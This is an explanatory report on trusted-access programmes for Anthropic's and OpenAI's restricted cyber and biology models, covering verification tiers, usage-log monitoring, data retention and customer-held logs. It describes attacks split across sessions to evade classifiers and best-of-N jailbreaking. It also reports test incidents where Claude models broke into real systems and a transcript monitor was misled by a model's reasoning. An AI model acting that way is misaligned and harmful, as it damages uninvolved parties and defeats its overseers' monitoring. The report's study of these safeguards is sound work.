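Anthropic invited its first partners. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that eleven launch partners would get Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. They were the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other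 organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Partners were to look for weaknesses in their own foundational systems and in open-source software, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised to provide up to $100 million in usage credits and to publish a report within 90 days. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes).

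In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water and hospital systems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had also admitted NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

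That month Anthropic also offered its partners Mythos 5 as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. It began selling the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that Mythos 5 lacked in some areas. The two product lines still differ mainly in what they refuse. The public Fable 5.1 can look for flaws in source code, but Anthropic passes requests for penetration testing or exploits to its Opus models. In ordinary work the difference is small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards.

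### Anthropic's three tiers

Since October, security teams have been able to apply for access to Mythos through a wider scheme, and Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into the scheme's top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
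| Red Team | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Only about 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in April, but independent researchers can now apply for the newer Mythos models. However, the Defense tier keeps more safeguards than the other two. No tier permits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic) or mass destruction of data.

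Anthropic asks for much more evidence from teams whose job is to attack systems. An established testing firm must show one independent credential in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted document or client reference from a recent job. A company's in-house team must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

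Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public register. It says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This is sensible because such evidence can be faked, which is also why an exporter compares a certificate's stamp with a known one.

Organisations must also attest to their security. For the Red Team tier, they promise background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic's software enforces some of the rules. For example, if an organisation exceeds its user limit in the Red Team or Specialized tier, all its workspaces lose special access until it is back within the limit.

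Approval normally covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic accepts services in which the firm's staff operate the model and customers receive only reviewed results, and some defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model. It does not yet approve products in which customers write their own prompts. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal.

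Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, although high demand has delayed Red Team decisions. Two days is enough time to check a passport and a business register, but probably not to question an applicant closely about its plans. Specialized applications have no target time because Anthropic reviews each one in depth with the US government.

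### Access for biologists

Both companies run separate programmes for biology. A penetration tester approved by Anthropic is still subject to the normal biology filters, because cyber approval changes only the cyber safeguards.

OpenAI launched its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, for American enterprises in April 2026. The company expects organisations to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, to have controls against misuse, and to restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two current tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research covers frontier biology. Discovery uses an older model, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly than Research. A Discovery user who wants access to Research needs another review.

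Someone authorised to represent the organisation applies, and a verified owner or administrator must then accept the terms. Approval for one university laboratory does not extend to the rest of the university, so a university email address is not enough. Approved staff may use the model only for internal work and may not share their credentials.

OpenAI also lets vetted organisations use its mainline models for biology through a special access programme for life-science research. OpenAI considers an applicant's biosafety controls and allows more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but still blocks help with weapons. It covers the cost of using GPT-Rosalind for developers working on early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

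Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is newer. By late August 2026, Anthropic had enrolled the program's first participants in partnership with the US government. Participants use Mythos with safeguards adapted to professional research, while the filters for other subjects stay on. Researchers can now apply to join.

### Does selection favour large American firms?

When a company chooses which organisations get the best security tools, some of those organisations' competitors go without. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

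The published lists partly support the complaint that large American firms get access first. Glasswing's eleven launch partners were all American, and all but the Linux Foundation were large companies. Nolan (2026) described them in Fortune as a group of Big Tech and cybersecurity firms. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-Rosalind were available only to US organisations at first, and OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories still covers only American universities.

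Anthropic's main reply is that it chose organisations whose software many others use. This is a strong argument for the first group of partners, because when Google repairs a flaw in Chrome, Chrome's users are safer without having to apply for access themselves. Anthropic has also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. It has since admitted foreign partners and opened its lowest tier to individuals. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI likewise describes its aim as democratizing access for defenders, and it made GPT-Rosalind available to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

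The reply is weaker where partners sell security themselves. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with firms that did not have Mythos Preview in April, and those firms' customers gained less from the head start. The security conditions also favour companies that can afford them. A small water utility may lack managed devices or a formal testing team, and relaxing the rules for it would make theft of its access more likely. It could instead hire an approved firm and receive the results, gaining some of the benefit without access to the model.

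### The arms-export counterparts

Most of these conditions have a close equivalent in the arms trade.

| Condition for AI partners | Arms-export counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identity or business verification | Check that the end user exists | AI companies verify all applicants, usually from a distance |
| Description of intended work | End-user certificate | No government vouches for the applicant |
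| Attested security controls | Certification of the storage site | AI companies rely largely on the partner's word |
| Named project or internet address | Promise to keep weapons in one place | Software can block use elsewhere |
| Limit on approved users | Quantity on the licence | Software can count users continuously |
| Ban on resale and embedding | Promise not to re-export | The AI rules also cover indirect use |
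| Separate approval for client work | Written consent to re-export | Anthropic reviews each service |

AI companies have an advantage over arms exporters where software can enforce a promise. To check whether the Emirates had kept its grenades, a Swiss official would have had to travel there and count them, whereas OpenAI can reject a GPT-6 Cyber request from an address that is not on the list. OpenAI's ban on sharing, resale and proxying is also clearer than the old Swiss declaration was about gifts.

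Arms exporters check physical security more thoroughly than AI companies do, at least for the most sensitive weapons. US officials inspect the storeroom before delivering a shoulder-fired missile, while Anthropic asks applicants to attest that they have background checks and managed devices. An honest applicant may still overestimate its own security, as companies often do before a breach. Visiting every applicant would be slow and expensive, but an outside audit of the organisations subject to the fewest restrictions would be closer to what exporters do for missiles.

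### What an identity check leaves open

Identity checks keep out people who won't give their real names and let the company know whom to hold responsible, though they reveal little about a partner's plans. They should also help deter misuse, because a suspended testing firm may lose a tool its business depends on and cannot easily reapply under a new name, whereas a suspended anonymous user can open another account in minutes.

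*Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for biology models, borrows its approach from banks' anti-money-laundering rules. It combines verified identity with monitoring of outputs and behaviour. The AI company needs monitoring to detect gradual misuse by an approved researcher, and it needs verified identities to attribute misuse to anyone.

An identity check cannot establish what an applicant intends to do. A tester who plans to attack a stranger's network has the same kind of passport and professional certificate as one who doesn't, and will describe the same kind of work on the application. The Philippine customs bureau that ordered 400,000 rifles was a real government body, but the order was still implausible. An AI company can ask whether a request for access suits the applicant's business, and both companies ask about intended work, but a testing firm has a good reason to want nearly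 everything an attacker would want.

The check also cannot predict later conduct. An approved firm may hire a dishonest employee, come under new owners or lose a contract that authorised its tests. Anthropic lets organisations add people after approval, and for its two higher tiers those people must belong to the team named in the application. The organisation still has to notice when one of them leaves or starts working for someone else. A hardware key shows that whoever logged in had the key, but that person may not be the one OpenAI verified.

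OpenAI says on its application page that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. In May it said that widening access would require stronger confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Passports, business registers and security keys help establish who the user is. The target and the authorisation can change with every job, so OpenAI would have to learn about them while the partner is using the model.

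## What can usage logs show about end use?

The company that runs a hosted model can record a partner's whole exchange with it. Suppose a penetration tester at an approved firm asks the model to check a client's login page for a known flaw. The log records the account, the time, the tester's prompt and the model's answer. If the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, the log also contains the commands it sends to other software (tool calls) and their results. A reader can see which address the model contacted, which passwords it tried and what it downloaded. A comparable record for Guatemala's jeeps would have listed every trip and every instruction to the drivers.

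Usage logs take so long to read that software does nearly all of the reading. The transcript Anthropic published of a single test, in which a Claude model attacked real computers, runs to 1,022 pages, according to the journalist Hakan in *Edition 14* (2026).

### From single requests to whole accounts

The simplest automated review uses a classifier to check one request at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a mode in which a classifier checks each action the model proposes before the action runs.

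An attacker can get around these filters by splitting a job into harmless-looking pieces. The attacker might ask in one session how a certain login system reports errors, and in another for a script that sends many requests quickly. Neither request looks like a break-in. *Magnet* (2026) tested this on nine models, comparing attacks made in a single message, in several messages in one conversation, and across separate sessions. Those spread across sessions succeeded 37.4% of the time on average. Refusals accounted for a smaller share of failed attacks when the request was split. Splitting made little difference to some models, but the paper argues that its success on others is reason enough to monitor the user as well as the request.

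To detect misuse split across conversations, a monitor needs a record of earlier ones. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a monitor that reads many separate conversations together and looks for harmful clusters, but attackers who split their requests could still often get past it. The paper also assumes that attackers would use weaker models for part of the work. If someone other than the restricted model's provider runs those models, the provider's logs won't include those requests.

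Linking accounts that belong to the same user is even harder. The company can compare the timing, wording and network routes of requests, but unrelated users may look alike, and a careful attacker's accounts may look unrelated. If the company wrongly links innocent users, their combined requests may look like an attack and get them blocked. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) tested defences against attackers who had some accounts that the company could not link. No setting reliably reduced successful attacks while keeping false blocks within the paper's limits.

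Trusted-access programmes make this easier because the company already knows which organisation each approved account belongs to. But a dishonest partner could use its approved account only for requests that other models refuse, and an anonymous account for everything else. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify and control the use of running models. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari found them ready only if the company deploying the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability.

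### Anthropic's 30-day rule

A company can compare requests over time only if it stores them. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models, which include the public Fable versions, to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Seen alone, any one of them may look like clumsy wording. Anthropic also gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of larger campaigns that classifiers can recognise only across many requests.

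Anthropic also said it needed the data to reduce false positives, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. This reason deserves as much attention as the first, because earlier requests can clear a user of suspicion. A request for a working exploit looks less alarming if the same person spent the previous week fixing that flaw in their own code.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

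The rule mostly affected businesses that had negotiated zero data retention, since Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned customers that the rule overrode those agreements for the new models. Some companies, including Microsoft, responded by restricting their employees' use of the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

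Anthropic has since softened the rule by letting eligible businesses use the Fable models without retention for their own internal work, temporarily, until they can move to customer-held logs. The published exemption does not mention the Mythos models, so trusted-access partners apparently still have to accept retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI also wants to find patterns across related interactions, but is testing a way to do it without keeping the data.

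Keeping logs for thirty days is enough to catch someone who tries hundreds of prompts in an afternoon. It is much less useful against an intruder who maps a network in March and returns in May, because Anthropic will have deleted the March logs by then unless they looked suspicious enough to keep.

### A search of 481 million transcripts

A company may need its logs long after the activity they record. In 2026, for example, Anthropic searched its old test records for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. These were failures in Anthropic's own testing, not misuse by customers, but the records resemble those of a partner's penetration test.

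In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Anthropic ran the tests without its usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do.

| Model | What it did to real systems |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over a machine with a password it found, and read one person's private information |
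| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of its data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems ran, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised the target was real |

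Anthropic began searching on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three of the incidents the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest activity dated from April, so the evidence had been in the logs for about three months before OpenAI's disclosure prompted anyone to look for it. The two victims that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

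That first search, which Anthropic delegated to an AI agent, missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the model had accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a conflicting network address, which made the task impossible. The model tried to stop eight times, but another misconfiguration kept the test running, and it eventually gained access to a stranger's machine.

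Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that the search had found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

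The wider search found all four cases, which is mildly reassuring. However, Anthropic designed the search after studying those cases, so it may be worse at finding other kinds of intrusion. The result also does not rule out less serious incidents.

Anthropic found the January case about seven months after it happened. If the company had deleted these transcripts after 30 days, as it does with customers' unflagged records, the evidence would have been gone by early March. Anthropic's tests suggest that the filters on its public models would have flagged and blocked the three incidents it studied closely. But the company loosens those filters for approved penetration testers, so the tests offer less assurance about their use.

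Searching partners' logs in the same way would also be harder. Internet access was a useful warning sign in tests that should have had none, but penetration testers routinely contact real addresses. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In such cases, a reviewer must distinguish permitted connections from forbidden ones.

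### Why most flags are false alarms

The four incidents involved seven test runs, so they accounted for fewer than one in a million of the flagged transcripts. Even a much more accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms if misuse were rare enough.

Suppose an AI company has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector flags 95% of the malicious accounts and only 0.1% of the innocent ones. It therefore flags 95 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, and the chance that a flagged account is malicious is:

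**95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%**

Now suppose the company adds a second detector, equally accurate and independent of the first. Independence means that among innocent accounts, a flag from one detector doesn't make a flag from the other more likely, and the same holds among malicious accounts. Of the accounts the first detector flagged, the second flags 95% of the 95 malicious ones, or about 90, but only 0.1% of the 10,000 innocent ones, or about 10.

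| Accounts flagged by | Malicious | Innocent | Chance that a flagged account is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Two independent detectors | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Two detectors that share half their false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

Requiring two flags misses about five more malicious accounts, which seems acceptable because it removes nearly all the false alarms. But this benefit depends heavily on the two detectors making independent mistakes. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's mistakes, as in the last row, 5,000 innocent accounts remain flagged and the second flag helps very little.

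Detectors make many of the same mistakes because they react to the same words. Anthropic ran the cyber classifiers from three of its models on the transcripts of three incidents. Each classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. The three warnings had a single cause, so they weren't independent evidence, and every harmless exercise with similar instructions would have triggered the classifiers too.

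Evidence from a different source, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or a complaint from a victim, is more likely to be independent. Even then, one innocent event can explain several warnings. A consultant who travels to a new client will log in from a new place and start testing unfamiliar systems on the same day.

A flag with a 1% chance of being right is a poor reason to suspend an account, though it may justify a review. Reviewing all 10,095 flagged accounts at half an hour each would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. A large AI company can do that once, but perhaps not every week.

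### Lawful work that looks like an attack

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is plausible only when most customers never discuss breaking into computers, which approved penetration testers do routinely as part of their work. Anthropic also ran its classifiers on the models' actions alone, without the instructions, and each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript. Many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the internet, while it was still doing the exercise as intended. The classifiers flagged hacking in general and could not distinguish authorised from unauthorised hacking. Anthropic does not use them in its own cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much.

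If 40% of an honest tester's turns set off a filter, nearly every tester will trigger it within an hour. Suppose a company improves the filter so that it flags only 40% of honest testers and still catches 95% of dishonest ones. If one of the company's 1,000 approved testers is attacking strangers, the filter will flag about 400 honest testers and probably the attacker. A flag therefore raises the chance that a tester is the attacker from 0.1% to only about 0.24%, so the company still knows very little about who the attacker is.

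The company could do better by comparing each partner's usage with the work that partner declared. Writing an exploit is normal for a security-testing firm but odd for a hospital team that joined to analyse malware. Even at a testing firm, a sudden jump in the number of targets would be a reason to ask questions. The company knows whom to ask because it has verified the organisation. A false alarm that leads to a short phone call does much less harm than one that locks a security team out during an emergency, so the company can follow up weaker signals from partners than from strangers.

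### What the log leaves out

The main thing to ask in that phone call is whether the target's owner agreed to the test, because the log doesn't record it. During its test, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. It almost never questioned that assumption. The prompts did not list which systems Claude was allowed to attack, so a reviewer with only the transcript could not have checked whether the company was a permitted target.

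When Anthropic replayed parts of that transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests it would be useful to require partners' testers to state the permitted targets in each session. The model could then refuse to go beyond those targets, and a reviewer could check its actions against them.

A statement of permission in the log doesn't prove that permission was given. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact would have caught Mythos 5 uploading its malicious package. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A dishonest tester could try to mislead an automated reviewer in the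 same way by typing that the client has agreed, so the reviewer should judge the actions separately from the user's explanation.

The harm may also not be visible in the logs. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model, but probably only because the model's output described the damage. Anthropic suggests that the harm may not have been clear from the transcript alone. Stolen data can look like any other data in a log, especially if the reader doesn't know whose it is.

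In biology, the events that matter most for end use usually happen after the log ends. If a researcher asks how to make a protein more stable, the log contains the question and the advice. It doesn't show whether anyone made the protein, who took it out of the freezer or what they did with it. A cybersecurity partner can create a similar gap by asking the model for attack code and running it on a separate machine, in which case the log doesn't show the target.

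### Evidence that could fill the gaps

For penetration tests, the most useful addition to the logs would be a list of approved targets, with dates and a client contact, which the partner files before each job. Software could compare this list with the addresses in the model's tool calls. An address outside the list would be a far better warning sign than aggressive wording, because honest testers would rarely target one except by mistake.

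The list would need checking, for the same reasons as an end-user certificate. The AI company could call the client using contact details it found independently. It could also ask the client to add a code to its website's settings, as website owners already do to prove their identity to other online services. This would show that whoever gave permission controls the site, but not that they had authority to approve an attack. Some clients will object to telling an AI company that their defences are about to be tested, and a firm responding to a break-in may have no time to file anything. The AI company could allow late filing in emergencies and check a sample of those cases afterwards.

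Comparing usage logs with public records can help reveal an attack that leaves public traces. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, lists the package that Mythos 5 uploaded. The entry appeared on 18 July, five days before Anthropic began to search its logs. Security researchers had the malicious code but did not know who was behind it, and Anthropic had not noticed the upload in its own records. If Anthropic had routinely checked its models' uploads against such databases, it could probably have found this incident within a day or two.

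Outsiders can use the same records to check the company's account. Following a tip from an online researcher, Hakan queried the public records of PyPI, the registry where the model had published the package, and found that PyPI had quarantined it within 18 minutes. Anthropic's September report had first said the package was removed after about 90 minutes, then corrected this to less than an hour. The records also showed 19 downloads that day through the standard installation tool, which is consistent with Anthropic's count of 15 affected systems because one machine can download a package more than once. Hakan points out that the method works only for someone who already has an idea of what to look for. Most break-ins leave traces only on the victim's own machines.

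An AI company could also check a laboratory's own records. It could ask a biology partner for its safety committee's approval of a project, or compare the project with the partner's orders from companies that make DNA. It could also send someone to visit the laboratory, as arms exporters send people to inspect storerooms. A visit would reveal unsafe working conditions or show that the laboratory does not exist. Counting the samples in a freezer would provide weaker evidence than counting missiles, because a researcher can grow copies of many samples and give them away while the originals stay in the freezer.

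## Who should hold the logs, and who checks the AI company?

When a bank asks a model to look for flaws in its payment system, the log ends up containing a description of those flaws. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, that description stays on a supplier's servers, which many regulated businesses found hard to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed systems that let the customer hold the records. This protects customers' secrets, but it also gives a customer who misuses the model some control over the evidence.

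### Why banks, hospitals and law firms objected

More than 100 businesses helped Anthropic design its alternative, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. They generally accepted the case for monitoring, and many already monitored their own staff. But they did not want another company to hold their data. A bank that adds a supplier to hold its data has to notify its customers, change its contracts and meet its own rules on storing and auditing sensitive information.

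They also objected to Anthropic's employees reading the records. Strict rules govern who may see legally privileged documents, unpublished financial information and reports on drug safety. Unlike an outsider, a law firm's own reviewers already have the training and clearance to handle such material. Hospitals have similar duties over patient records.

Courts can also order a supplier to hand over whatever it holds. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites The New York Times' copyright lawsuit, which compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. If a hospital keeps the only records, a lawsuit against its supplier cannot expose them, though a court could still order the hospital to produce them.

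In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the 30-day rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and previewed its own system on 19 August 2026. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in early September. Arms exporters face the same pressure when a rival supplier asks buyers for fewer promises.

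### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

When an employee of a participating customer uses Claude, a record of the activity can go into the customer's own cloud account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The customer controls the encryption keys and decides who may open the files. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and for signs of stolen logins. If they find any, they alert the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to review the activity.

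Customers can decide separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review, so some may still let Anthropic's staff look at flagged conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the window, so outsiders cannot tell how slowly an attacker would have to work to avoid detection.

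Anthropic describes the system as a response to the risks of "Mythos-class models, like Claude Fable 5.1", but its announcement does not name the less restricted Mythos models that approved penetration testers use. FIS, a financial technology company, says the new system will extend its work in Project Glasswing, so at least one trusted-access partner expects to use it in some form.

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases and make it broadly available in autumn 2026. Customers have to apply, and the request form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that applying does not guarantee access. It is unclear how many customers had access by December.

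### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI already ran automated checks on customers with zero data retention, but those checks assessed each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions.

Convective, a consultancy, read OpenAI's setup guide and explains how the storage works in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. The system keeps an interaction if a classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. It encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's storage, where they expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the file's location, but no copy. If the customer also manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record.

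When the automated systems find a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that disagrees can appeal and choose which records to share.

Because the system stores only some interactions, an attacker may be able to keep most of a split-up job out of the record. Suppose that the classifier refers none of the attacker's requests and that the sampling policy picks 1% of requests at random, a rate invented for this example. Finding a pattern takes at least two stored requests. If the attacker sends n requests, the chance of that is:

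**1 − 0.99ⁿ − n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹**

The chance is about 1.7% for a job of 20 requests and about 60% for one of 200. Sampling is therefore much better at revealing long campaigns than short ones, and the system depends on its classifiers to detect the short ones.

OpenAI began rolling out the system in phases on 22 September to customers who reach its models through their own software. Consumer ChatGPT plans are not eligible. By late November OpenAI had listed the system in its developer documentation, which also refers customers to a technical white paper.

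Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, so cybersecurity partners must obtain it separately. OpenAI tells organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention to check that they have set up Private Safety Processing. Private Safety Processing therefore applies to at least one restricted model, but OpenAI's announcement does not list the models it covers.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
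|---|---|---|
| Records kept | Rolling window of traffic | Referred interactions and a sample |
| Location | Customer's cloud account, if it chooses | Customer's storage |
| Who gets the alert | Customer | Customer; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Models named | Fable 5.1, as an example | GPT-6 Cyber, for customers with zero data retention |
| Rollout | In phases, planned for autumn 2026 | In phases, from 22 September 2026 |

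OpenAI also has a version for customers whose model access does not allow zero data retention. In this version, OpenAI stores encrypted records on its own servers, and its staff cannot read them unless the law requires it.

### What a dishonest customer could do

Both systems work best when the customer is the victim. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from businesses. If a criminal is using a bank employee's login, the bank wants to know, and its security team can quickly ask the employee whether they made the requests. An honest company also wants to know if one of its own employees is misusing its access.

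But if the director of a small penetration-testing firm uses the model to break into strangers' networks, Anthropic's system sends the alert to the director's own firm, where the director can ignore it. Anthropic's announcement does not say whether Anthropic also gets a copy, or whether the firm must report what it finds. Anthropic's real-time filters may still block some of the requests, but Anthropic loosens them for approved testers.

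OpenAI would at least know that an alert had occurred, but an alert for severe hacking activity means little at a firm whose job is hacking. OpenAI would probably have to ask the firm for an explanation, and the director would choose what to show.

The director could also delete the records. Convective reports that customers must set their storage to keep records for the full 30 days, but whoever administers the storage can presumably change that setting. The index should let OpenAI notice that a file is missing, but not learn what it contained.

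Withdrawing the encryption key might have the same effect without deleting anything. OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ*, a general guide to customer-managed keys, says that OpenAI has only the permissions the customer grants. If Private Safety Processing works the same way, a customer could stop the software from reading old records. The AI company could respond by cutting off the customer's access until the software can read them again, much as the Commerce Department restricts companies it cannot inspect. Neither company's announcement mentions such an automatic penalty.

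OpenAI can go further with a suspected customer by withdrawing zero data retention for particular models and letting its staff read conversations that its classifiers flag, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It must notify the customer in writing beforehand, which gives a guilty customer time to change its behaviour, as Golden Sentry's announced visits do. The warning might stop the misuse, but OpenAI can't recover conversations it never stored.

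Honest customers may ignore evidence too, because most alerts are false alarms and reading them takes staff time. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that zero data retention moves the work of investigating to the customer but does not remove it. A large bank has a team for this, but a small water utility may have one person, who could stop opening alerts after the first fifty turn out to be harmless.

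### A comparison with weapons inventories

Weapons exporters rely on partners in a similar way when they cannot inspect for themselves, as the United States did when Ukraine counted its own missiles. AI companies have better evidence in one respect, because their own systems create the record when the model answers. A partner therefore cannot make a false entry like those in some of Ukraine's reports.

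The AI company may know less about what happens after a customer receives an alert. Ukraine had to report its losses, and American staff could check its reports against their own lists of serial numbers. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe a similar reporting duty for those customers.

Anthropic could require the customer to state within a week whether an alert was a false alarm, a stolen login or misuse by an employee, and how the customer responded. Anthropic wouldn't need to read the customer's conversations to do this. A dishonest director would lie, but an auditor could later check that specific statement against the records. Anthropic could also look for partners that dismiss nearly every alert. Somebody at Anthropic would need to read the replies promptly, which American officials often failed to do with Ukraine's loss reports.

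### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log lets someone detect changes to records they do not hold. It uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Even a small change to the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from a good hash to the contents. In a simple version, each new hash covers both the new record and the previous hash:

**hash n = H(record n, hash n − 1)**

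Here H is the public formula for calculating the hash. Suppose the penetration-testing firm has 100 records, and the AI company calculated each hash as the model answered and kept the last one. If the director deletes record 40, the chain breaks. The director could calculate a new chain from the remaining 99 records, but its last hash would not match the one the company kept. The company can therefore prove that someone tampered with the log, even though it never stored the conversations.

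This also makes appeals fairer, because the company can check that nobody has edited the records a customer shares to clear its name. But the hash can't restore a deleted conversation, and it doesn't cover requests that the system never recorded. Some cloud services partly address deletion by letting a customer lock files so that even its own administrators cannot delete them before a set date. An AI company could require such locks for its most dangerous models.

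### What secure hardware can prove

Honest customers have the opposite worry. OpenAI promises that its staff see only the category and severity of an alert, but customers cannot see what happens on OpenAI's machines. Gogia argued that the design is feasible and that verification is the hard part. The white paper may help customers understand the design, but it can't prove that the software running today matches it.

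Secure hardware can provide some of that proof. Some chips can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Before a customer sends data, the chip calculates a hash of the loaded program and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program the customer or an auditor has already examined. This process, called remote attestation, could also protect the AI company by showing that a monitor running in a customer's cloud is the version the company supplied.

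*OpenPcc* (2026) describes a working prototype for Intel processors and Nvidia H100 chips. The prototype combines attestation of both kinds of chip with a tamper-proof log of the software, so outsiders can check which version handled their requests. It runs on hardware companies can already buy, so cost and engineering effort are probably bigger obstacles than feasibility.

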